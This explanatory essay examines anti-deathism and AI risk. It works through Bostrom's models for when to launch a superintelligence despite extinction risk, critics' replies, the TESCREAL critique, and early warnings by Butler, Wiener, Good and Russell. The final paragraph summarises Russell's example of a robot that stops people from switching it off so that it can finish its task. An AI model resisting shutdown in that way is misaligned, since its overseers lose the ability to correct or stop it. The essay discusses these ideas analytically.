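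Academic philosophers have mostly made more modest replies. John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures a person wants only once from those they can enjoy repeatedly, with suitable breaks. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) consider several kinds of immortality and boredom in *Immortality and Boredom* and argue that immortality need not be boring in any of these senses. Gustafsson and Kosonen advised the philosopher Larry Temkin to try some new music after he complained that he had worn out his favourite rock music, most of it from the late 1960s and early 1970s.

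The philosopher Samuel Scheffler pointed out that Williams's argument applies to very long lives as much as to endless ones, according to an essay published by the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom and James Hughes founded. Makropulos was tired of life at 342, less than half the average lifespan that Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate for people who do not age. If most people were like her, curing ageing would increase the length of their lives far more than the value.

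Still, most people are probably not like her, and those who are could stop taking the treatment, as she did. Boredom would then limit the benefit of a cure without giving anyone a reason to refuse it at eighty. The worry about change is harder to answer. Suppose a person retains 99% of their psychology from each year to the next, and cares about their future self in proportion to what remains. By the formula that Gustafsson and Kosonen use for this case, even an endless life is worth only 99 years to that person now:

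0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99

Yudkowsky's solution to boredom makes this problem worse because it requires a great deal of change. The reply in *Cryonics* avoids the problem only if an unbroken chain of stages is enough, however little of the original person remains. Philosophers still disagree about such questions. In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Fischer defends radically longer lives, while Stephen Cave emphasizes the problems of boredom, meaninglessness, overpopulation and injustice.

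### The dragon and the train tracks

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a fairy tale by Bostrom, makes his plainest case against accepting ageing. A dragon eats thousands of people every evening, rising to a hundred thousand by the end of the story, and the king builds a railway to deliver them. Nobody has ever managed to hurt the dragon, so people accept it as part of life, and learned men explain that it gives life meaning. Then scientists discover a material that can pierce its scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality makes an eloquent speech about the blessing of a finite life, and a small boy says he wants his granny back. The adviser's speech is largely in the words of real opponents of life extension, of whom Bostrom cites Leon Kass.

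The elders in the story are as healthy as the young, which lets Bostrom separate the badness of death from that of growing frail, though he says in the accompanying "Moral" that he wants to extend healthy life and not the years of sickness at its end. Like Yudkowsky, he also counts the people who would die in each year of delay.

Bostrom's dragon analogy is effective against the idea that death is acceptable because it is normal, but it is less helpful for thinking about what happens after ageing ends. Killing a dragon is obviously good for everyone, whereas ending ageing could lead to overcrowding or leave the same people in power for centuries. Bostrom mentions overpopulation but leaves the problem to the people who would live longer.

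"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" is an urgent story, but its king decides to wait. A week before the planned launch, the scientists tell him that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. After almost an hour's thought, he sends them away to check everything again. The dragon kills a hundred thousand people a day, so 146 million would die in four years, and the extra week is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. His caution is even more relevant to AI, because he could build another missile, but nobody could try again after a superintelligence had killed everyone. Yet when the dragon is dead, he regrets that they did not start years earlier.

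Bostrom thanked Aubrey de Grey for commenting on a draft of the story. Thirteen years after it was published, the Methuselah Foundation's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* described it as "a clear call to action".

Two years after the fable appeared, Yudkowsky argued in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007) that the case needs no special premise. He thought it was good to save a six-year-old girl lying on a railway track or to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease, and he saw no reason why this should change when the person is 95 or 150. Anyone who disagrees must add an age at which life changes from good to bad and explain why it is that age. He considered transhumanism simpler than ordinary humanism because it leaves out this exception.

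This puts the burden of proof in the right place. But the principle that life is good doesn't settle how to choose between lives. Someone with one dose of a medicine could think that saving a child and saving a 150-year-old are both good, and still give the dose to the child. The essay also doesn't deal with people like Linda, because everyone in its examples already exists. A reader can therefore agree with all of it and still hold a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only for those who would otherwise have lived.

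### Does the long-term future depend on long lives?

The impersonal argument for preventing extinction is older than extropianism and doesn't depend on people living longer. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill only 80 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent every later generation. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* describes how researchers have since applied the same reasoning to asteroids, climate change and pandemics.

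| | People now alive can expect ordinary lifespans | People now alive might live for centuries or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Person-affecting view** | Extinction is a huge disaster, comparable to other great causes of suffering | Extinction and delay both cost far more, so safety competes with speed |
| **Impersonal view** | Extinction loses all future generations, so safety comes first | Safety still comes first |

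Concern for the long-term future therefore does not depend on anti-deathism. Transhumanists may have come to this concern more readily than other people because they already took space settlement and uploading seriously, though that is an inference about their psychology. Anti-deathism changes the conclusion much more for people who hold a person-affecting view, because it gives them a personal stake in the distant future and a reason not to wait too long for it.

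Bostrom's two works support different priorities for the same reason. *Astronomical Waste* implies that a total utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of research on ageing, however much the fable moved them. The works are easier to reconcile if the cure for ageing comes from ordinary biology, because research on repairing old cells can go as fast as possible without endangering humanity. The conflict is much sharper for people who expect the cure to come from a superintelligence.

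## Does saving people alive today justify faster AI?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper released in February 2026, Bostrom concludes that saving people alive today often justifies faster AI for someone who counts only those people and expects superintelligence to end ageing. He argues that such a person should accept a high risk of extinction rather than wait many decades for a safer machine. But the best launch time in his models ranges from immediately to never, depending on how dangerous the machine is and how quickly research makes it safer.

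The paper considers only the person-affecting view. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work that he admits "might never get done". *Astronomical Waste* had put safety far ahead of speed on that impersonal view. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

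### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as its opponents often do. A patient with severe heart disease can expect to live several more months without an operation. The chance of a fatal attack on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient during surgery or give them many more years in better health. Whether to have it, and when, depends on how good those years would be and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

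Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who declines the operation still has heart disease. He counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. The two outcomes are alike only on a person-affecting view, which here means considering only people alive today, because people who die one by one without superintelligence still leave descendants.

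### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have forty years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

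Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general condition also allows for a change in how good life is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, in which people live another sixty years instead of forty.

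| Years left after a successful launch | Limit if life is equally good | Limit if life is twice as good | Limit if life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

One reader of Bostrom's LessWrong version asked what the trade-off looks like to someone who places no value on living longer. Setting *m*₁ equal to *m*₀ in the general condition represents this case. Only quality of life then matters, so the limit is 50% if life becomes twice as good and zero if it doesn't improve.

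Another reader pointed out that the average holds only if everyone gets the treatment. If one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, the average would rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when the machine is safer. In Bostrom's next model, the chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate *m*₀. If the launch comes after *t* years, the expected number of years of life is

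E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is greatest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

With *r* = 0.1, or roughly 10% a year, this comes to

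(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 19%

A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.5 ÷ 0.194) ÷ 0.1, or about nine and a half years, to fall to 19.4%. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because a fall of exactly 10% each year corresponds to a slightly higher *r*, about 0.105.

The launch level is the risk at which waiting another year no longer improves a person's chance of reaching the long life. They have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. When the launch risk is 50%, half of those deaths would have happened at the launch anyway, so deaths during the wait lower the chance of reaching the long life by about 1.25 percentage points. Safety research raises it by about five points, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 19%, the loss and the gain are both about two points.

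The table shows the launch level and the best wait for several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
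| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure is a correction of the 14.3 years in Bostrom's table. A reader who programmed the model found that the formula gives 31.4 years.

An early launch is better if research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. When progress is very slow, waiting gains almost nothing and people die in the meantime. When it is very fast, a year or two of waiting is enough. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is at most about nine and a half years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8% a year. With no progress at all, the launch level is 97%, as in the first model.

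Once the new lives are very long, extending them further makes little difference. Bostrom told one critic that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. If people lived for ever after a successful launch, the risk level at which to launch in the worked example would rise only from 19% to 20%. A small gain in lifespan does change the answer. If people could expect only sixty years instead of forty, they should wait until the risk fell to about 7%, which would take twenty years if it started at 50%.

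The yearly risk of death strongly affects the results, and the model overstates it for the near future. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of forty more years of life, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year among the world's 8 billion people. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, based on Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive are decades from death. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the launch level to about 7% and lengthens the wait to about twenty years when starting from a 50% risk. The true wait would be a little shorter, since the people waiting would age and die at a higher rate. Even so, the model's single-digit delays depend heavily on the assumption of a constant 2.5% risk.

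### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the model so far, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as next year. Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time, to make the model more realistic. The middle column below follows from his formulas, and the last column comes from his tables.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait from a 50% risk that falls 10% a year |
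|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also bring diminishing returns | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting lowers the limit so much because it reduces the value of the extra years. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while an ordinary expectation of 40 years is worth about 18. Someone who discounts the future at this rate still has reason to launch a fairly safe machine, but no reason to accept a chance of death anywhere near 97%.

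A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk from launching that was falling by 10% a year should still wait, because they would want the best chance of reaching it. Under these assumptions, they should launch immediately only if the risk were below about 34%.

Quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. If it stays the same, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

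The last assumption deals with caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, though both choices give the same life expectancy. Bostrom models this reluctance with a standard formula from economics:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*)

Here *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life, *u* is its value to the person, and a higher *γ* means more caution. He sets *γ* to 0.26, a typical figure from research on how people value their health. A life twice as long is then worth 2^0.74, about 1.67 times as much. A 50% chance of that longer life is worth only 84% as much as the life the person already has, so they refuse the coin toss.

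This makes people wait longer, but not much longer. In the table's example, they still launch when there is a 21% chance that everyone will die. The research measured attitudes to a person's own lifespan, so such mild caution may not describe how people feel about the death of their whole family and everyone else they know.

### Whose timetable?

An average hides sharp conflicts of interest between people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the rate in the worked example, then by the same formula an eighty-year-old with ten years left should want to launch almost immediately. But a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so launching this year instead of next would not make them more likely to survive the year.

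Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching advanced AI earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left in which to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, which would favour a much later launch. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The old would then gain little from a successful launch, while the young could lose most of a normal life. He thinks people find this view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost independence, which rejuvenation would remove.

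He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives. But people who would give up so little time for better health may also be unwilling to risk all their remaining time on faster AI.

Grandparents may want to delay AI for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry it for the sake of their parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

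### A short pause near the end

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Until a machine capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they have the machine, because they can then test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. He expects progress to slow after they solve the easier problems.

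In one of his scenarios, the machine is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Research reduces the risk by 5% a year until the machine exists, at a rate of 70% a year for the next three and a half months or so, by 25% over the following year, and by only 5% a year after that. The risk therefore develops like this:

| Stage | Risk at the end |
|---|---|
| Five years before the machine exists | 39% |
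| First 0.3 years with the machine | 27% |
| The next year | 20% |

The risk falls about as much in the few months after the machine arrives as in the previous five years. In the model, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch, when progress slows again.

If people could also choose how quickly to reach that point, their best choice in the model would be to skip the first five years, build the machine at once and pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years before the machine was originally due to be built, but at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the burst of progress, for which he offers a plausible argument but no measurements.

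He also models a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the machine is, and its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the machine each time their work has reduced the risk by another 20%, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In this model, it is best to launch early if the machine keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing postpones the average launch by a year and a half and reduces the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points, because people no longer delay machines that are probably safe enough.

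In practice, a pause could go badly wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to try another, or drive the work into military programmes and less cautious countries. Computers might keep improving in the meantime, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch.

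A voluntary pause by the leading developer worries him least, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the leader's advantage at a few months. That might be long enough for the first burst of safety work in his scenario, but not for the year that follows. A longer pause would require rivals or governments to agree, so it would face more of the dangers he lists.

### Economists' models of growth, death and risk

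Bostrom notes in a short survey that most earlier formal work took the impersonal view. Much of it builds on the economist Charles Jones's research. In 2007 Jones and Robert Hall pointed out that extra spending benefits people less as they grow richer, while an extra year of life remains valuable. Rich societies therefore spend a growing share of their income on health. In 2016 Jones argued that the same reasoning can make it best to restrain economic growth, or to direct research towards saving lives and making technology safer.

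Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020 and reached a conclusion more favourable to faster growth. He suggested that humanity may be advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then increase the danger in the short term but improve the chance of long-run survival, because people would get through this period sooner.

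In Jones's 2024 model, AI makes the economy grow faster but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner has to decide how long to run it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, since people who are already rich have little reason to risk their lives for more. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk. Jones concludes, much as Bostrom does from a different argument, that longer lives can justify dangers that greater wealth cannot. Tom Houlden later extended the model to include economic growth without AI and the safety progress that a pause might bring.

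Damon Binder's 2021 model is the closest to Bostrom's. It compares the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence with the continuing risk of some other catastrophe while waiting. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk of that other catastrophe. The risk level at which launching is best in Bostrom's model follows almost the same rule, with ordinary deaths in place of catastrophes. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the chance of success rises from 80% by two percentage points a year. That is a proportional increase of 2.5%, which equals the yearly death rate Bostrom assumes.

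The length of the delay depends heavily on whose survival counts. An individual faces a 2.5% yearly risk of death in Bostrom's model, but humanity's yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI is presumably far lower. If it were 0.1%, Binder's rule would delay the launch until the risk from AI fell to about 1%. That would take 39 years if the risk started at 50% and fell at the rate in the worked example.

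### Does the 97% figure mislead?

The figure attracted more criticism than anything else in the calculations. One reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing horrifying. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

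Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be very misleading. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and he included it because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that the killing would also leave a gross inequality between the survivors and the dead.

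He describes the simple model's claim correctly, but the reader's comparison also applies to the later models. In the example with a late pause, the launch happens at a 20% risk, which by the same arithmetic is like killing one person in five.

Bostrom's wording has not always been so careful. In the copy of the paper on his website, he writes that it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, where the LessWrong copy has "plausible". Both copies are labeled version 1.0, and the LessWrong copy still had that label in August 2026.

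### Would people accept these odds?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most on AI, but Bostrom's paper shocked him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that hardly anyone would accept such a trade. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd.

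He accepts that an analyst could call these people confused about what they really want, but regards acting on that judgement as extreme paternalism. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Häggström's prediction is a reasonable guess. Hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics, even though it endangers nobody else. This suggests that analysts should be careful about assuming that people place a high value on extra centuries of life. It doesn't prove that people place little value on them, since many presumably doubt that cryonics works.

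Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism of the surgery analogy. A patient decides whether to have an operation, he argued, but Bostrom calculates the best date for humanity without asking what people want. Many want their children to flourish or the world to continue, and a count of life-years barely reflects these wishes. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a decision regardless of who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't explain what would entitle a company or government to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

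Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy that others draw from his results. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future generations. He particularly feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei of Anthropic to press ahead, though Amodei has since called for a slowdown.

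### The people the models leave out

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the choice of a person-affecting view had settled the answer in advance. If only the present generation matters and only superintelligence can save it, then people should gamble almost everything on superintelligence. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked the whole future on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

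Bostrom replied that he did not consider the person-affecting view correct as a complete theory, though it might be part of a more plausible one. He thought it useful to study complicated ethical questions one part at a time, as his earlier papers had done with the impersonal view. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka pointed out that governments plan decades or centuries ahead in their climate and nuclear-waste policies. Both can be right, because someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still think extinction far worse than a peaceful death for everyone now alive.

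Even a little concern for future people changes the results considerably. The reader who corrected the table also calculated the effect of people now alive giving up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk of extinction that falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people an average of 1,120 more years. A 10% sacrifice leaves them with 1,008 years and extends the wait to eleven years. The longer wait lowers the chance of extinction from about 19% to about 6%, but under the model's assumptions almost a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch.

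If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. The case for haste is therefore much less secure than the paper's many variations suggest. Bostrom varies his assumptions about how long and how well existing people would live, but he never gives future people any weight.

Several readers also pointed out that the models omit outcomes worse than extinction, such as a superintelligence leaving large numbers of people alive in permanent servitude or pain. Someone who thinks such a future is likely should want a safer machine than the models require, and might prefer never to launch one.

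### Curing ageing some other way

Bostrom acknowledges that the case for haste also weakens if ordinary medicine can keep people alive while they wait. Suppose people became confident that, within five years and without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90%. He calculates that they could then wait fifty years for a much safer superintelligence, with fewer deaths over that time than in ten years at today's rate (5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5).

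His launch formula gives a similar result. If the yearly risk of death fell by 90%, to 0.25%, people should wait until the risk from the machine was below 2%. If the machine's risk started at 50%, that would take about 34 years instead of nine and a half.

Discounting reduces this effect in his fuller models. In one scenario, where the machine already exists and its risk starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates. If ordinary medicine had already reduced death rates to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years with a 3% discount rate and 34 years with a 1.5% rate. Even if people stopped dying, someone impatient for a better life might still want a launch eventually.

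One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom examines eight scenarios for progress in AI safety but treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case, though he accepts that it could considerably delay the best launch date. His main tables therefore assume that ordinary medicine will hardly reduce death rates before the launch. This is a serious gap because his argument rests on how many people die each day, but filling it would require forecasts as uncertain as de Grey's.

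Bostrom answered without giving a probability. He said longevity research had made slow progress but might go faster with help from AI well short of superintelligence, which he saw as another reason to pause late. He thought there was a decent chance that cryonics already preserves people well enough, and perhaps has for decades. But he also thought that social obstacles and the interruption to a person's life deter almost everyone from it. He agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to make a slower approach to superintelligence worthwhile for people now alive. His reasoning gives a donor who wants AI developers to take more time a reason to fund research on ageing.

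## Does the shared history discredit concern about AI risk?

The shared history is a good reason to check the arguments about AI risk carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. Several critics go further, tracing the fear of superintelligence to a small circle of people who hoped to live for ever and concluding that everyone else should distrust it for that reason.

### Seven outlooks and one acronym

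The best-known version of this criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the existential-risk community before turning against it. They were writing a paper about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities, and they kept having to list the same overlapping movements. Torres suggested the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope people will merge with their machines and spread through the universe. Longtermists think improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

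In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the TESCREAL bundle and compares it to a religion, with eternal life, resurrection through cryonics, and AGI as its god. Torres sees people who want to race ahead with AI and people who expect it to kill everyone as one group that wants a future of immortality and space settlement, and disagrees mainly about how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

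In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres describes two waves of eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change the population by influencing who had children, while their successors from the 1970s onwards looked to genetic engineering and other new technologies. Gebru and Torres conclude in the paper that the old prejudices survive among people building AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. A reader could accept this advice without accepting any of the history.

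### Fear of death as an explanation

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, pays more attention to death. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) attacks what he calls the ideology of technological salvation, the belief that technology can solve every human problem, including death. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that believers expect to stop worrying even about death once the AI arrives.

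Becker repeatedly identifies fear of death as the motive behind the talk of rationality, according to *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of his book on Soft Machines. The reviewer, who wrote an e-book against transhumanism in 2016, met Eric Drexler and Aubrey de Grey at a Foresight weekend in San Francisco in 2005, and found that most people there expected nanotechnology to bring abundance, an end to old age, and machines that would merge with humanity or surpass it.

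Gareth Watkins gives a similar reading of Yudkowsky in his New Statesman essay. He draws on the literary critic Frank Kermode's argument that people imagine apocalypses to give history the clear shape of a story. But Watkins admits that he can't say whether AI will kill everyone. His explanation of why Yudkowsky might be drawn to the subject doesn't show whether Yudkowsky is right.

Fear of death is also too broad an explanation. Becker attributes it both to Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity to save him, and to rationalists and effective altruists, many of whom fear the Singularity. Kritik Bakis' *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* quotes Becker's line "Hasten the Singularity, and you can ignore death itself". That describes Kurzweil and the teenage Yudkowsky well, but not the Yudkowsky who now campaigns for a worldwide ban. If the same fear can lead one person to speed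 up AI development and another to try to stop it, identifying that fear doesn't show which of them has judged AI correctly.

Becker also has objections that don't depend on anyone's psychology. He complains that nobody has defined AGI properly, and that climate change and inequality are political problems that no machine could solve without taking over the world. Del Río Rodríguez, in *More Everything Forever, A New Book Critique of EA*, takes these objections more seriously than what he calls the "psychologizing" at the end of Becker's chapter on effective altruism. He also thinks Becker says far too little about the money effective altruists have given to fight malaria and poverty.

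### What the critics would have to show

Critics of AI safety often run four claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same people took part | Posts, staff lists, memberships | Many participants who belonged to only one group |
| The same donors paid | Accounts and donor lists | Large donors with no interest in ageing |
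| AI-risk researchers inherited their ideas from transhumanists | Citations and authors' own accounts | The same ideas in earlier or unconnected writers |
| The conclusions are therefore suspect | A particular mistake that came from the origin | An argument that still works without the transhumanist premises |

The evidence of personal overlap is strong for the leading figures before about 2012. Torres adds that Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, effective altruism's main organisation. But Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven outlooks as a TESCREAList. Three of the 21 possible pairs involve only rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, so a person could qualify while having no interest in uploading, cryonics or life extension.

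Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has joked that he has never met a cosmist but is apparently great friends with them. The cosmist whom Torres quotes, Ben Goertzel, did work for the Singularity Institute but rejected its central fear.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, is the most careful reply to the thesis. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders see shared assumptions. The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. A medieval peasant would notice similar common ground between Republicans and Democrats. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

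James Hughes, who helped turn the World Transhumanist Association into a formal organisation, goes further. He and Eli Sennesh have described the TESCREAL thesis as a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. That is too dismissive, because people who disagree can still have a common history, as Catholics and Protestants do.

The claim about money was much truer in 2010 than it is now. Morris's *What is TESCREALism?*, a sympathetic account of the 2024 paper, calls the discussion of AI's existential risk "substantially Peter Thiel-funded". Thiel once supplied a third or more of the Singularity Institute's income, but his gifts ended in 2015 and make up about 4% of the donations on MIRI's list.

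In the 2023 conversation, Gebru recalls somebody telling her more than ten years earlier that Thiel had given the main speech at an effective altruism conference and urged people to work on AI. Her account is second-hand, but it roughly fits Thiel's appearance at the movement's first summit in 2013.

### Who worried first?

Citations are one way to test whether later thinkers inherited an idea. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) applies this test to a related subject, whether AIs might deserve moral or legal rights. Its keyword search found transhumanism in only 15 works, or 5.6% of those it examined. But it also found that six of the seven references in one 2011 essay were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism. So a movement can have little presence in a literature as a whole and still matter a great deal to particular authors.

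Concern about AI risk predates the networks and funders it shared with the life-extension movement, which partly answers the question. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites his letter alongside Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

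The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the worry its modern form in an article in *Science* in 1960. He had seen a program learn to play draughts (checkers) better than the man who wrote it, and concluded that a machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee. He also warned that because the machine acts much faster than its makers, they may not realise something has gone wrong until it is too late to intervene. He argued that people should therefore be quite sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. This is very close to the problem Yudkowsky set himself forty years later, but Wiener came to it through concern about automation and nuclear war, not through a hope of escaping death.

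I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of machine self-improvement in 1965. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay on the Singularity, so the transhumanists inherited this idea from Good. But Good was only partly a forerunner of the cautious side, since he opened his paper by declaring that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early.

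Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and its first edition in 1995 already raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he developed Wiener's point about purposes. A robot told only to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. This argument doesn't depend on the robot fearing death or its makers wanting immortality.

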